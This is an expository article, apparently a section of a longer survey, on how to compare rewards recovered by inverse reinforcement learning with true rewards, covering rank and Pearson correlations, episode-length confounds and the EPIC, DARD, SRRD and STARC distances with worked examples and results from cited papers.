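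Ties distort rank coefficients in the other direction. If the true reward is 1 on the step that reaches a goal and 0 on the other 99 steps, a recovered reward could rank the goal step first and still have a Spearman coefficient of only 0.17. This happens when it gives each of the other 99 steps a slightly different value, because ranking ignores how small the differences are.

### Why squared error is a poor substitute

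Another option is to average the squared differences between the two rewards. Researchers often convert this error to R² by dividing it by the error of the best constant prediction, which is the mean of the true rewards, and subtracting the result from 1.

| Recovered reward | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled copy | 36.7 | −1.17 |
| Swapped | 24.0 | −0.42 |
| Near miss | 5.6 | 0.67 |
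| Zero | 45.3 | −1.68 |
| Constant 5.33 | 16.9 | 0 |

The scaled copy leads to the right choice whichever options are available, but its error is larger than the swapped reward's. Multiplying the copy by ten would reduce its error to zero without changing any policy. A negative R² means that the recovered numbers are further from the true ones than the constant is, which may only reflect a difference in units. The constant has a higher R² than the scaled copy even though it can't train anything.

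The evaluator can remove the effect of differing units by fitting the best straight line from the recovered reward to the true one. R² then equals the square of Pearson's coefficient, 0.83 for the near miss and 0.08 for the swapped reward. Squaring removes the sign, though, so a negated copy of the true reward would score a perfect 1.

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, measured both squared error and policy return. They recognised that an agent with inaccurate reward values can still behave correctly if it gets the relative value of its actions right. Their algorithm, BASIS, first trains on several tasks with known rewards and then infers the reward for a new task from demonstrations. It had the lowest squared error in a fruit-gathering grid and two driving simulators. But BASIS had trained on numerical rewards from the same environment, while IQ-Learn, a competing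 algorithm, had only demonstrations. Part of the gap between them may therefore come from a difference in units.

Squared error makes more sense when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the evaluator compares the weights. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) scale the error in each direction by the curvature of the loss function that the algorithm minimises. Where the demonstrations can't distinguish two sets of weights, the loss is flat, so the difference between them adds nothing to the error. They prove that this scaled error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. It is a fair measure of how well an algorithm uses its data, but it misses any error that the demonstrations can't reveal and a new environment would.

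### Single steps and whole episodes

The sample can consist of single transitions or of episodes, with the rewards summed over each episode. These two choices can give completely different correlations.

In one example, a ten-step episode succeeds and another fails. The true reward is 10 on the last step of the successful episode and 0 everywhere else. The recovered reward is 1 on every step of the successful episode and 0 on every step of the other. Both rewards give the same total for each episode, so the correlation between episode totals is 1. Across the twenty individual steps, the correlation is 0.23, because the recovered reward is spread evenly over ten steps, nine of which have a true reward of 0.

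A recovered reward can also correlate almost perfectly with the true reward over steps but rank episodes in the wrong order. Suppose the true reward alternates between 5.1 and −4.9 in one 100-step episode and between 4.9 and −5.1 in another, and the recovered reward swaps these two patterns. The correlation over steps is 0.999. But the true totals are 10 and −10 while the recovered totals are −10 and 10, so the correlation over episodes is −1.

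Correlating the two rewards' totals over whole episodes is the better test of whether the recovered reward ranks familiar behaviour correctly, because policies are judged by their total reward. If the reward will be used in a new environment, where steps combine in new ways, correlating the rewards on single transitions is more informative. However, potential shaping can greatly change that correlation without changing the best policy.

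### How episode length can produce a high correlation

The best-known correlation in this literature is probably the one that Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, reported for Hopper, the one-legged robot. Their algorithm learns a single function Q(s, a), the long-run value of each action for an expert who errs in the maximum-entropy way. It derives both the policy and the reward from that function. With V(s) as the value of a state, the recovered reward is

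r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Garg and colleagues learned a reward from ten demonstrations, summed it over each episode, and compared the totals with the true totals. The Pearson correlation was 0.99, against 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, a simpler method that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the agent's own. They conclude that their rewards are almost linear in the true ones and suitable for inverse reinforcement learning.

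Episodes in Hopper end when the robot falls, and better policies stay up longer, so even a correlation of 0.99 may not be conclusive. Suppose a sample contains three episodes of different lengths, using invented numbers that are plausible for a hopping robot.

| Length | True return | Constant +1 | Backwards reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 500 | 1,250 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
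| Correlation with true return | 1 | 0.997 | 0.978 |

A constant reward of +1 per step contains no information about hopping, yet its correlation with the true return is 0.997. The backwards reward in the last column is worse than uninformative, because it gives worse hopping a higher reward per step. It averages 3, 2.5 and 2 per step in the three episodes, while the true reward averages 2, 2.5 and 3. Its total is still highest in the longest episode.

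IQ-Learn's formula shows one way episode length could affect the total learned reward. In the maximum-entropy model, Q(s, a) equals V(s) plus a term that depends on how likely the expert is to take the action. If V stays close to a positive number v throughout an episode and the extra term is small, each step's reward is about v − γv, or (1 − γ)v, which is a nearly constant bonus for staying up.

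From the 0.99 alone, a reader can't tell whether IQ-Learn's reward for Hopper describes hopping or just counts steps. The reward may still be informative, and how much episode length matters depends on how much it varies in the sample. The evaluator should therefore also report the constant reward's correlation on the same episodes. If that is 0.997, neither IQ-Learn's 0.99 nor its lead over GAIL's 0.90 shows that its reward captures more than episode length.

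Among the other tasks Garg and colleagues list, CartPole again has a correlation of 0.99. Every step in CartPole earns +1, so a correlation over steps would be undefined and the figure must refer to episodes. The true return is then the length of the episode, and a constant reward would have a correlation of exactly 1. The coefficient for HalfCheetah is lower, at 0.86, but it is better evidence that the algorithm learned something about the task, because all episodes there are equally long and a constant reward would have an undefined correlation.

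Dividing each total by the number of steps removes most of the problem. In the invented example, the correlation becomes undefined for the constant reward and falls to −1 for the backwards reward. Dividing also discards any real information in the episode length, such as the value of not falling over, so the correlation of totals should be reported as well. Sampling episodes of equal length also works if there are enough good and bad ones.

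### Which states go into the sample

Even over single steps, the correlation depends on which steps the evaluator samples. If the sample contains only options A and B, the swapped reward has a Pearson coefficient of 1 and the near miss has −1. If it contains only B and C, the coefficients are reversed.

In practice, the most important division is between states the demonstrator visited and states it didn't. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured correlation separately on the two groups. In their experiments, many agents with different rewards acted in the same environment, and an agent's unvisited states were those that only other agents reached. Before comparing, the researchers converted the true reward so that it averaged zero across the actions in each state, as the reward recovered by their method does.

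Their method, LowRank, assumes that the agents' behaviour combines a few shared patterns in different proportions, so data from one agent can fill gaps in another's. They compared it with two methods that treat each agent separately, IQ-Learn and the approach from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. They also compared it with a method that sorts the agents into four clusters and learns a reward for each. The table gives Pearson correlations on unvisited states for 128 agents, averaged over ten seeds. The environments are a simulated highway, a grid of four rooms with coloured objects to collect, and a recommender system whose users tire of topics.

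| Method | Highway, 100 decisions per agent | Highway, 500 | Four rooms, 500 | Recommender, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowRank | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Four clusters | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Classification and regression, separate | −0.10 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| IQ-Learn, separate | −0.07 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With 100 decisions per agent on the highway, the separate methods' rewards correlate slightly negatively with the true reward in situations their own agent never encountered. More data largely fixed this on the highway, where an agent eventually sees most situations. It hardly helped in the recommender system, where increasing the data from 100 to 500 decisions raised the classification method's correlation only from 0.13 to 0.18. Users there click on what they like until they tire of it, so some combinations of past clicks stay rare no matter how long the users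 are observed.

Tran and colleagues also checked that the gaps themselves cause the errors. They deleted observations from the agents whose preferences were most informative about certain states. The error grew with the number of these deletions, mainly in the aspect of the reward that those agents had revealed. The amount of data lost does not explain this alone, because they deleted equally many observations in a control group without targeting those agents.

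Errors in unvisited states can matter when a change in the environment leads the agent into those states, as the recommender experiment showed. With the original recommendations, policies trained on IQ-Learn's rewards were competitive, even though those rewards were nearly unrelated to the true ones outside the visited states. Tran and colleagues then made each user's favourite topic appear less often, which pushed behaviour into unfamiliar states. For every additional 10 percent of time spent in such states, policies from the two separate methods lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return, while LowRank's policies showed no clear loss.

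A correlation computed only on an expert's own steps would have missed this weakness. But some other agent had visited the states called "unvisited" here, so these figures do not cover states that no agent visited. A new policy may enter such states when it starts to train.

### Nine methods and two coefficients

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares recovered and true rewards for nine methods on six tasks. The paper's own method, LFIRL, first trains a diffusion model to imitate the expert. This model generates actions by gradually removing noise, and it shows which small changes to an action would make it more or less like the expert's. LFIRL uses this to derive action values, then derives a reward from those values without training a policy on the reward.

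The other methods include two adversarial methods that build a diffusion model into the classifier (DIFO and DRAIL), a maximum-likelihood method (ML-IRL) with an offline version, and two more offline methods (CLARE and ValueDICE). The table gives Pearson's coefficient followed by Spearman's, computed on the same sample of states and actions for every method. In Kitchen, a robot arm completes household subtasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Pen, a robot hand manipulates a pen.

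| Method | Average of six tasks | Push-T | Kitchen | Pen | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.82 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.72 |
| DIFO | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.67 |
| AIRL | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.74 |
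| ValueDICE | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.79 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| CLARE | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.79 | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.74 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.62 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.47 / 0.58 |

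LFIRL has the highest Pearson coefficient on five of the six tasks and the highest Spearman coefficient on a different set of five. On average, every method has a higher Spearman coefficient than Pearson coefficient, so the recovered rewards tend to match the order of steps more reliably than the differences in reward between them. Some rankings change considerably with the choice of coefficient. On Push-T, CLARE ties for sixth place by Pearson's coefficient and for second by Spearman's. Differences in reward matter for training a policy because rewards are summed over many steps, so evaluators interested in training policies should give Pearson's coefficient more weight.

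IQ-Learn comes second to last here, with an average of 0.53, compared with the earlier 0.99 on Hopper. The two figures are compatible because the tasks and data differ, and because Chen and colleagues compared single steps, where a constant bonus for staying up doesn't raise the correlation.

Another test was whether each reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones on Push-T and Pen. On Push-T, the reward from the offline version of ML-IRL correlated moderately with the true reward over single steps, at 0.45 and 0.53. But when its rewards were summed over each trajectory, it classified only 43 percent of trajectories correctly, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

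### Ranking whole trajectories

For some purposes, only the order of the trajectories' returns matters. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) judge rewards by the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025. The evaluator collects trajectories from the same starting state, ranks them by true return and by recovered return, and computes Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings. If there are no ties, a coefficient of τ means that the two rewards order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all trajectory pairs the same way, so 0.8 corresponds to 90 percent. The shared starting state matters because potential shaping then shifts all the discounted returns by the same amount, apart from a term for the final state.

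Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill ran their experiments on the same three problems as Hatgis-Kessell's earlier work on repairing rewards: traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin. This time they did not judge rewards by training policies on them, partly because training any policy in these simulators takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal one is not feasible. They also argue that the coefficient reflects how a reward ranks all trajectories, while policy performance reflects only the ones it ranks highest.

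In the simpler of the two approaches compared, a language model wrote a reward function from a written description of the goals. In the approach that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, language models first chose a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases in a pandemic. A language model then stated preferences between imagined outcomes, and the algorithm fitted the features' weights to those preferences. For an insulin reward that puts health risks first, and with a very detailed description, the simpler approach reached a coefficient of 0.21 and the proposed one 0.84. This means they ordered about 60 and 92 percent of pairs, respectively, as the true reward does. For the simpler goal of maximising average traffic speed, writing the reward directly gave a coefficient of 1.00.

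Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each reward on 500 trajectories, saved at various stages while a policy trained on the true reward. These range from clumsy to expert behaviour, so they suit a test of overall ranking. In a separate set of experiments, a simulated judge supplied the preferences. They had fitted this judge to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories, so the scores from those experiments are probably too high. This does not affect the insulin and traffic figures above, because a language model supplied the preferences for those.

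The trajectory alignment coefficient has the same problem with episode length. In the invented Hopper example, a constant reward of +1 ranks all three episodes correctly and gets a perfect score. The coefficient can also be computed for methods that don't produce a reward function. The same experiments report it for a baseline that can't serve as a reward for training because it scores only whole trajectories, not individual steps.

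Because the coefficient counts every pair equally, it can also stay high when the recovered reward is wrong about which trajectory is best. Suppose a recovered reward ranks 500 trajectories correctly, except that it moves the worst one to the top. An agent that maximised this reward would choose the worst trajectory, but only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are wrong, so the coefficient only falls from 1 to 0.992.

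## Comparing rewards after removing differences that do not change the best policy

Potential shaping does not change the optimal policies, but the shaped reward can correlate poorly with the original over single steps. For example, suppose a world has two states, x and y, and the agent chooses its next state at every step. The true reward is 1 for arriving in y and 0 for arriving in x, and γ is 0.9. The shaping potential is Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = −2.

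| Transition | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | True, canonical | Shaped, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | −1.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to go to y and stay there. With the shaped reward, an agent that starts in x and follows this policy receives −0.8 once and then 1.2 on every later step, for a return of −0.8 + 0.9 × 12 = 10. Moving back and forth between the states gives a return of only 5.3, and staying in x gives 0. Yet the Pearson correlation between the true and shaped rewards is −0.37, so an evaluator who looked only at the correlation would wrongly reject the shaped reward.

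The last two columns show both rewards after canonicalisation, which maps all rewards that differ only by shaping to the same standard reward. The columns are identical, so their correlation is 1.

### How EPIC removes the shaping

The canonical values in the table come from a method that Gleave and colleagues call Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The evaluator first picks a distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S′ be states drawn independently from the first, and A an action drawn from the second. The canonical form of a reward R is

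C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The three added terms use the mean reward for transitions out of s′, the mean reward for transitions out of s, and the mean reward overall. In the example, the shaped reward averages −0.4 for transitions out of x, 1.6 for transitions out of y, and 0.6 overall. The canonical value for moving from x to y is therefore −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.5.

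This works because a potential also changes those averages. Raising Φ(s) by one lowers the reward of every transition out of s by one, so it also lowers the average for leaving s by one. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. The remaining constant is zero as long as S and S′ have the same distribution.

The second step deals with scale. EPIC takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions the evaluator samples, and turns it into a distance:

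D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It is a pseudometric, which means that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be 0 for two different rewards, as it should be when they are equivalent. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward takes a lot of computation. A benchmark's designer can fit an approximation that takes less computation and establish once that it lies within some distance ε of the true reward. A recovered reward's distance from the true reward is then at most ε more than its distance from the approximation.

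In large environments, the evaluator estimates the averages from samples. For 25 comparisons in a simple simulated task, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took over four hours.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret. Write J for true return, and let π₁ and π₂ be optimal for the true and recovered rewards. Then

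J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The number K expresses the condition on coverage. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. If the evaluator's sample leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the guarantee is gone. The bound doesn't otherwise depend on the transition probabilities, so it also applies in environments where nobody has trained a policy.

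The bound is very loose, however. In the two-state world, with the four transitions equally likely under the coverage distribution, K is 4 because the optimal policy soon makes the transition from y to y with certainty. The root mean square of the true reward is 0.71, so the bound is about 450 times D. No policy in this world can lose more than 10, so the bound rules out nothing until D falls below about 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but a measured distance of 0.1 gives no useful forecast of regret.

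The EPIC distance can also reveal a difference that regret measured in one environment does not show. Path and Cliff, the grid rewards whose optimal policies differ only when the agent may slip, have an EPIC distance of 0.27, equivalent to a correlation of 0.85. Two other rewards on the same grid, Sparse and Dense, have an EPIC distance of 0 even though they look very different, because Dense is a rescaled and shaped copy of Sparse.

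Gleave and colleagues got these values by giving every state and action equal weight. In larger environments, they recommend broadly covering all plausible transitions. Covering only the expert's path leaves out too much, and including physically impossible moves wastes samples and makes K larger.

### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives. The first, episode return correlation, computes the same Pearson distance from the total rewards of whole episodes. As with the trajectory alignment coefficient, shaping has little effect if all episodes start in the same state, but if the starting states differ, a large enough potential can outweigh the real returns and produce almost any correlation.

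The second alternative searches all rewards equivalent to the recovered one for the reward with the smallest average difference from the true reward. It then divides this difference by the one that remains when the same search starts from a reward of zero everywhere. A score of 1 therefore means that the recovered reward gets no closer to the true reward than the zero reward does. The search needs gradient descent over a neural network that represents the potential, and it often stops before finding the closest reward.

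Equivalent rewards should have a distance close to zero, but both alternatives to EPIC gave large distances in a simple task where a point moves along a line towards the origin. The episode return distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 and the nearest-point distance was 0.58, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. However, Gleave and colleagues report one case where episode returns were more informative. When they compared rewards for making the Hopper robot run or do backflips, EPIC put every running reward at about 0.71 from every backflip reward, while episode returns also reflected whether the two rewards favoured the same direction.

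They then measured how far each of the four rewards they had recovered in PointMaze was from the true reward. The test transitions came from a policy that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two.

| Recovered reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Episode returns, random | Episode returns, expert | Nearest point, random | Nearest point, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
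| Fitted to true labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| Trajectory comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.360 | 0.009 | 1.333 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.523 | 0.817 | 2.706 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.803 | 0.722 | 1.067 | 2.040 |

EPIC ranks the rewards in the same order whichever transitions it uses, and each reward's distance varies by less than a factor of two. This order also matches the ranking by returns after retraining. On random transitions, the nearest-point measure places the state-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from comparisons, but only twice as far on expert transitions. Some of the nearest-point measure's values are above its theoretical maximum of 1, and these are errors.

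The EPIC distances of the state-action AIRL reward correspond to correlations of −0.20, −0.73 and −0.60. On these transitions, the reward tends to be higher where the true reward is lower, so it isn't just a noisy version of the true one. The comparison favours the first two rewards, because Gleave and colleagues trained them on transitions from the same kinds of policy that supplied the test transitions, while AIRL's training data came from an expert and from its own policy.

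### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form averages the reward over transitions from s to randomly drawn states, even if the agent could not reach them in one step. For a robot in a house, this includes teleporting to another room. A reward written by hand has a sensible value for such transitions, but a neural network trained without them will output arbitrary values. These values then affect the canonical value of every ordinary transition.

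Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, keep EPIC's formula and change where the states come from. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw S′ from the states that can follow s, and S″ from those that can follow s′:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

The shaping cancels as before. Only the last term still contains transitions that may be impossible, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′. However, S′ and S″ are both close to where the agent already is.

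They tested the distance in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm touches a target. One reward they tested was a shaped copy of the true reward that returned random noise for impossible transitions. They then fitted two networks to this shaped reward, one on real transitions only and one on randomly combined states. They learned a fourth reward from comparisons. The table gives distances on transitions from a random policy.

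| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted, real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted, random combinations | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
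| Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, policies trained with the network fitted to real transitions are as good as any, but that network's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.690, close to that of an unrelated reward. The network fitted to random combinations has an EPIC distance of only 0.014. The two networks differ only in whether their training included the impossible transitions, so those transitions must account for almost all of the distance.

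In Reacher, EPIC also gets the order wrong. It puts the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than the one fitted to real transitions, although policies trained on the reward from comparisons get less than half the return. DARD gets the order right, but its distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return falls from 82 to 33. Either small errors in the reward matter a lot in this task or the optimiser contributed to the fall.

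DARD needs a model of the environment, and an inaccurate one can make two rewards look more alike than they are. Wulfe and colleagues got nearly the same distances with learned models, except for Reacher on an expert's transitions, where the distances were somewhat too low. DARD also works badly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps and a reward that changes smoothly with distance. Subtracting the averages over neighbouring transitions then leaves little but the network's noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, where EPIC did well.

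### Transitions nobody recorded

A separate problem arises when the evaluator has rewards only for a fixed set of recorded transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) that an agent limited to single steps on a 10-by-10 grid can make fewer than 400 different transitions, while EPIC's averages range over at least 10,000. The usual estimate sums the available rewards but divides by the number there would be if none were missing, so each missing transition counts as a reward of 0.

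They show the effect in an example with eight states, where every transition has a reward of 1 plus shaping from a random potential. The canonical value should be 0 whatever the potential is. Over 1,000 random potentials, the standard deviation of EPIC's estimate for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 percent missing. With 77 percent missing, EPIC is mostly comparing leftover shaping, since the unshaped reward is only 1.

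Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes its averages over the transitions in the data and adds four terms to cancel the shaping that this leaves behind:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

Here S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s, respectively. S₃ are all the starting states in the data, and S₄ are the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. In the first six of the eight terms, the second state follows the first, so the data are likely to contain the transition. The last two terms pair states that may not follow each other, but Nyanhongo and colleagues chose them so that at least some of the pairs must be in the data.

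The proven limit on leftover shaping, relative to the size of the canonical reward, is a third as large for SRRD as for EPIC and half as large as for DARD. The proof assumes that the data contain nearly all the transitions of the first kind. It also measures the size of the canonical reward by an upper limit that grows with the number of terms. SRRD has twice as many terms as the other two, so part of its advantage comes from dividing by a larger number.

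Experiments by Nyanhongo and colleagues are better evidence. They drew separate samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it on a 20-by-20 grid, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD came closest to 0 at low coverage. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, coverage stayed below 10 percent however long it explored, and EPIC did little better than correlation without canonicalisation.

Another experiment used the distances to guess which of several agents a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards among those whose agents were known. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. In a simulated drone battle, for example, it identified 78 percent of agents from one type of recovered reward, compared with 64 percent for EPIC and 65 percent for DARD. This shows that SRRD is good at telling agents apart, but the experiment doesn't test whether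 a smaller distance means less regret.

### Two different ideas of equivalence

EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies in every environment. An evaluator who cares about one environment may want a looser definition. In a fixed environment, how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states does not matter, as long as the average stays the same. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution.

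In *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) build a family of distances on that result. For each distance, the evaluator canonicalises both rewards to remove shaping and redistribution, divides each by its size, and measures the distance between the results. A reward whose canonical form is zero everywhere stays at zero, because dividing it by its size would mean dividing by zero.

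Their simplest canonical form starts with any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and its value V(s), the return it expects from each state under the reward in question:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

This is the advantage of action a, or how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from V(s), which cancels the change in R. In the two-state world, a random policy's values are 5 in both states under the true reward, and 5 and 7 under the shaped one. The canonical rewards are again −0.5 and 0.5.

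The following example shows where the two ideas of equivalence differ. At each step, an agent presses one of two buttons, and a fair coin then lands heads or tails regardless of which button it pressed. The true reward is 100 for heads and −100 for tails, plus 1 for pressing the first button. One recovered reward has the correct values for the coin but gives the extra point to the second button. Another gives the extra point to the first button, as it should, but swaps the values for heads and tails.

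| Recovered reward | Button it favours | EPIC distance (0 to 1) | STARC distance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right coin, wrong button | second | 0.005 | 2 |
| Wrong coin, right button | first | 1.000 | 0 |

The agent cannot influence the coin, so only the button matters. The first reward has an EPIC distance of almost 0 but leads to the worst available policy, while the second has a distance of almost 1 but leads to the best. If the agent later gained control of the coin, the first reward would lead to the better policy, and STARC would have to be recomputed with the new transition probabilities.

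Skalse and colleagues turn this contrast into two requirements. A distance d is *sound* if, for some fixed number U, any move to a policy that the recovered reward rates at least as highly satisfies

true return lost ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × d

It is *complete* if, for some fixed L above zero, there is always such a move that loses at least L times the same quantity. Soundness means that a small distance implies a small worst-case regret, and completeness means that a large distance implies a large one. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues do not expect anyone to improve on the family by much.

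They prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. This is compatible with the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues, because that bound is proportional to the size of the true reward, not to the gap between its best and worst policies. In the coin example, the reward's size is about 100 while the button is worth only 1 per step, so a bound that is small relative to the reward can still allow the agent to lose everything it can influence. EPIC is incomplete because some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies alike in every environment.

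DARD does not satisfy completeness in every environment either. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does. They compare two rewards that are zero on every transition in the cycle and differ only on impossible transitions. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive. Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD's formula can change a reward in ways that shaping cannot, and that applying the formula a second time can change the result again.

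### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues also tested the distances in small random environments with 32 states and four actions, where they could compute the regret exactly. They compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards and correlated each distance with the regret between the two optimal policies.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
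| STARC, ordinary Euclidean length | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

The last two rows differ only in how they measure the size of a reward and the distance between two of them. This choice can matter more than the canonical form. When Skalse and colleagues kept EPIC's canonical form but measured size and distance by the largest single value, the resulting distance's correlation with regret fell to 0.052. STARC's canonical form did better than EPIC's in 40 of the 42 ways of measuring.

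The environments suit STARC because their transitions are random and its definition allows for reward to be redistributed among next states. In a deterministic benchmark, each action in a given state has only one possible next state, so redistribution only changes the rewards of impossible transitions. The rewards were also random functions, so they lack the errors a network trained on demonstrations can have in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Even the best distance leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained.

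In large environments, the evaluator has to estimate V by training a network to predict the fixed policy's returns. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can be about as demanding as training a policy, a step that direct comparison was meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider estimating V practical wherever reinforcement learning is practical, because it needs only sampled transitions and the policy never changes.

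Accuracy is the more serious problem. In the Reacher environment, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between the true reward and four alternatives whose actual distances from it are known or easy to guess.

| Reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Small second target added | small | 1.26 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
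| Negated | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances rank the rewards correctly, but an equivalent reward gets 0.90 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this is because the estimate sums absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the negated reward is too low, not too high. Both errors move the estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards, as independent errors in the two value networks would. Evaluators who report such a distance should also report the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward, because the 1.26 can't be interpreted without the 0.90 for comparison.

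### Where the zero reward falls

Plain correlation and the EPIC distance are both undefined for a zero reward, but the STARC distance is defined. With Euclidean length, every reward that prefers some policies to others is at distance 1 from the origin after the division, while the zero reward stays at the origin. The distance between the zero reward and any nontrivial true reward is therefore exactly 1.

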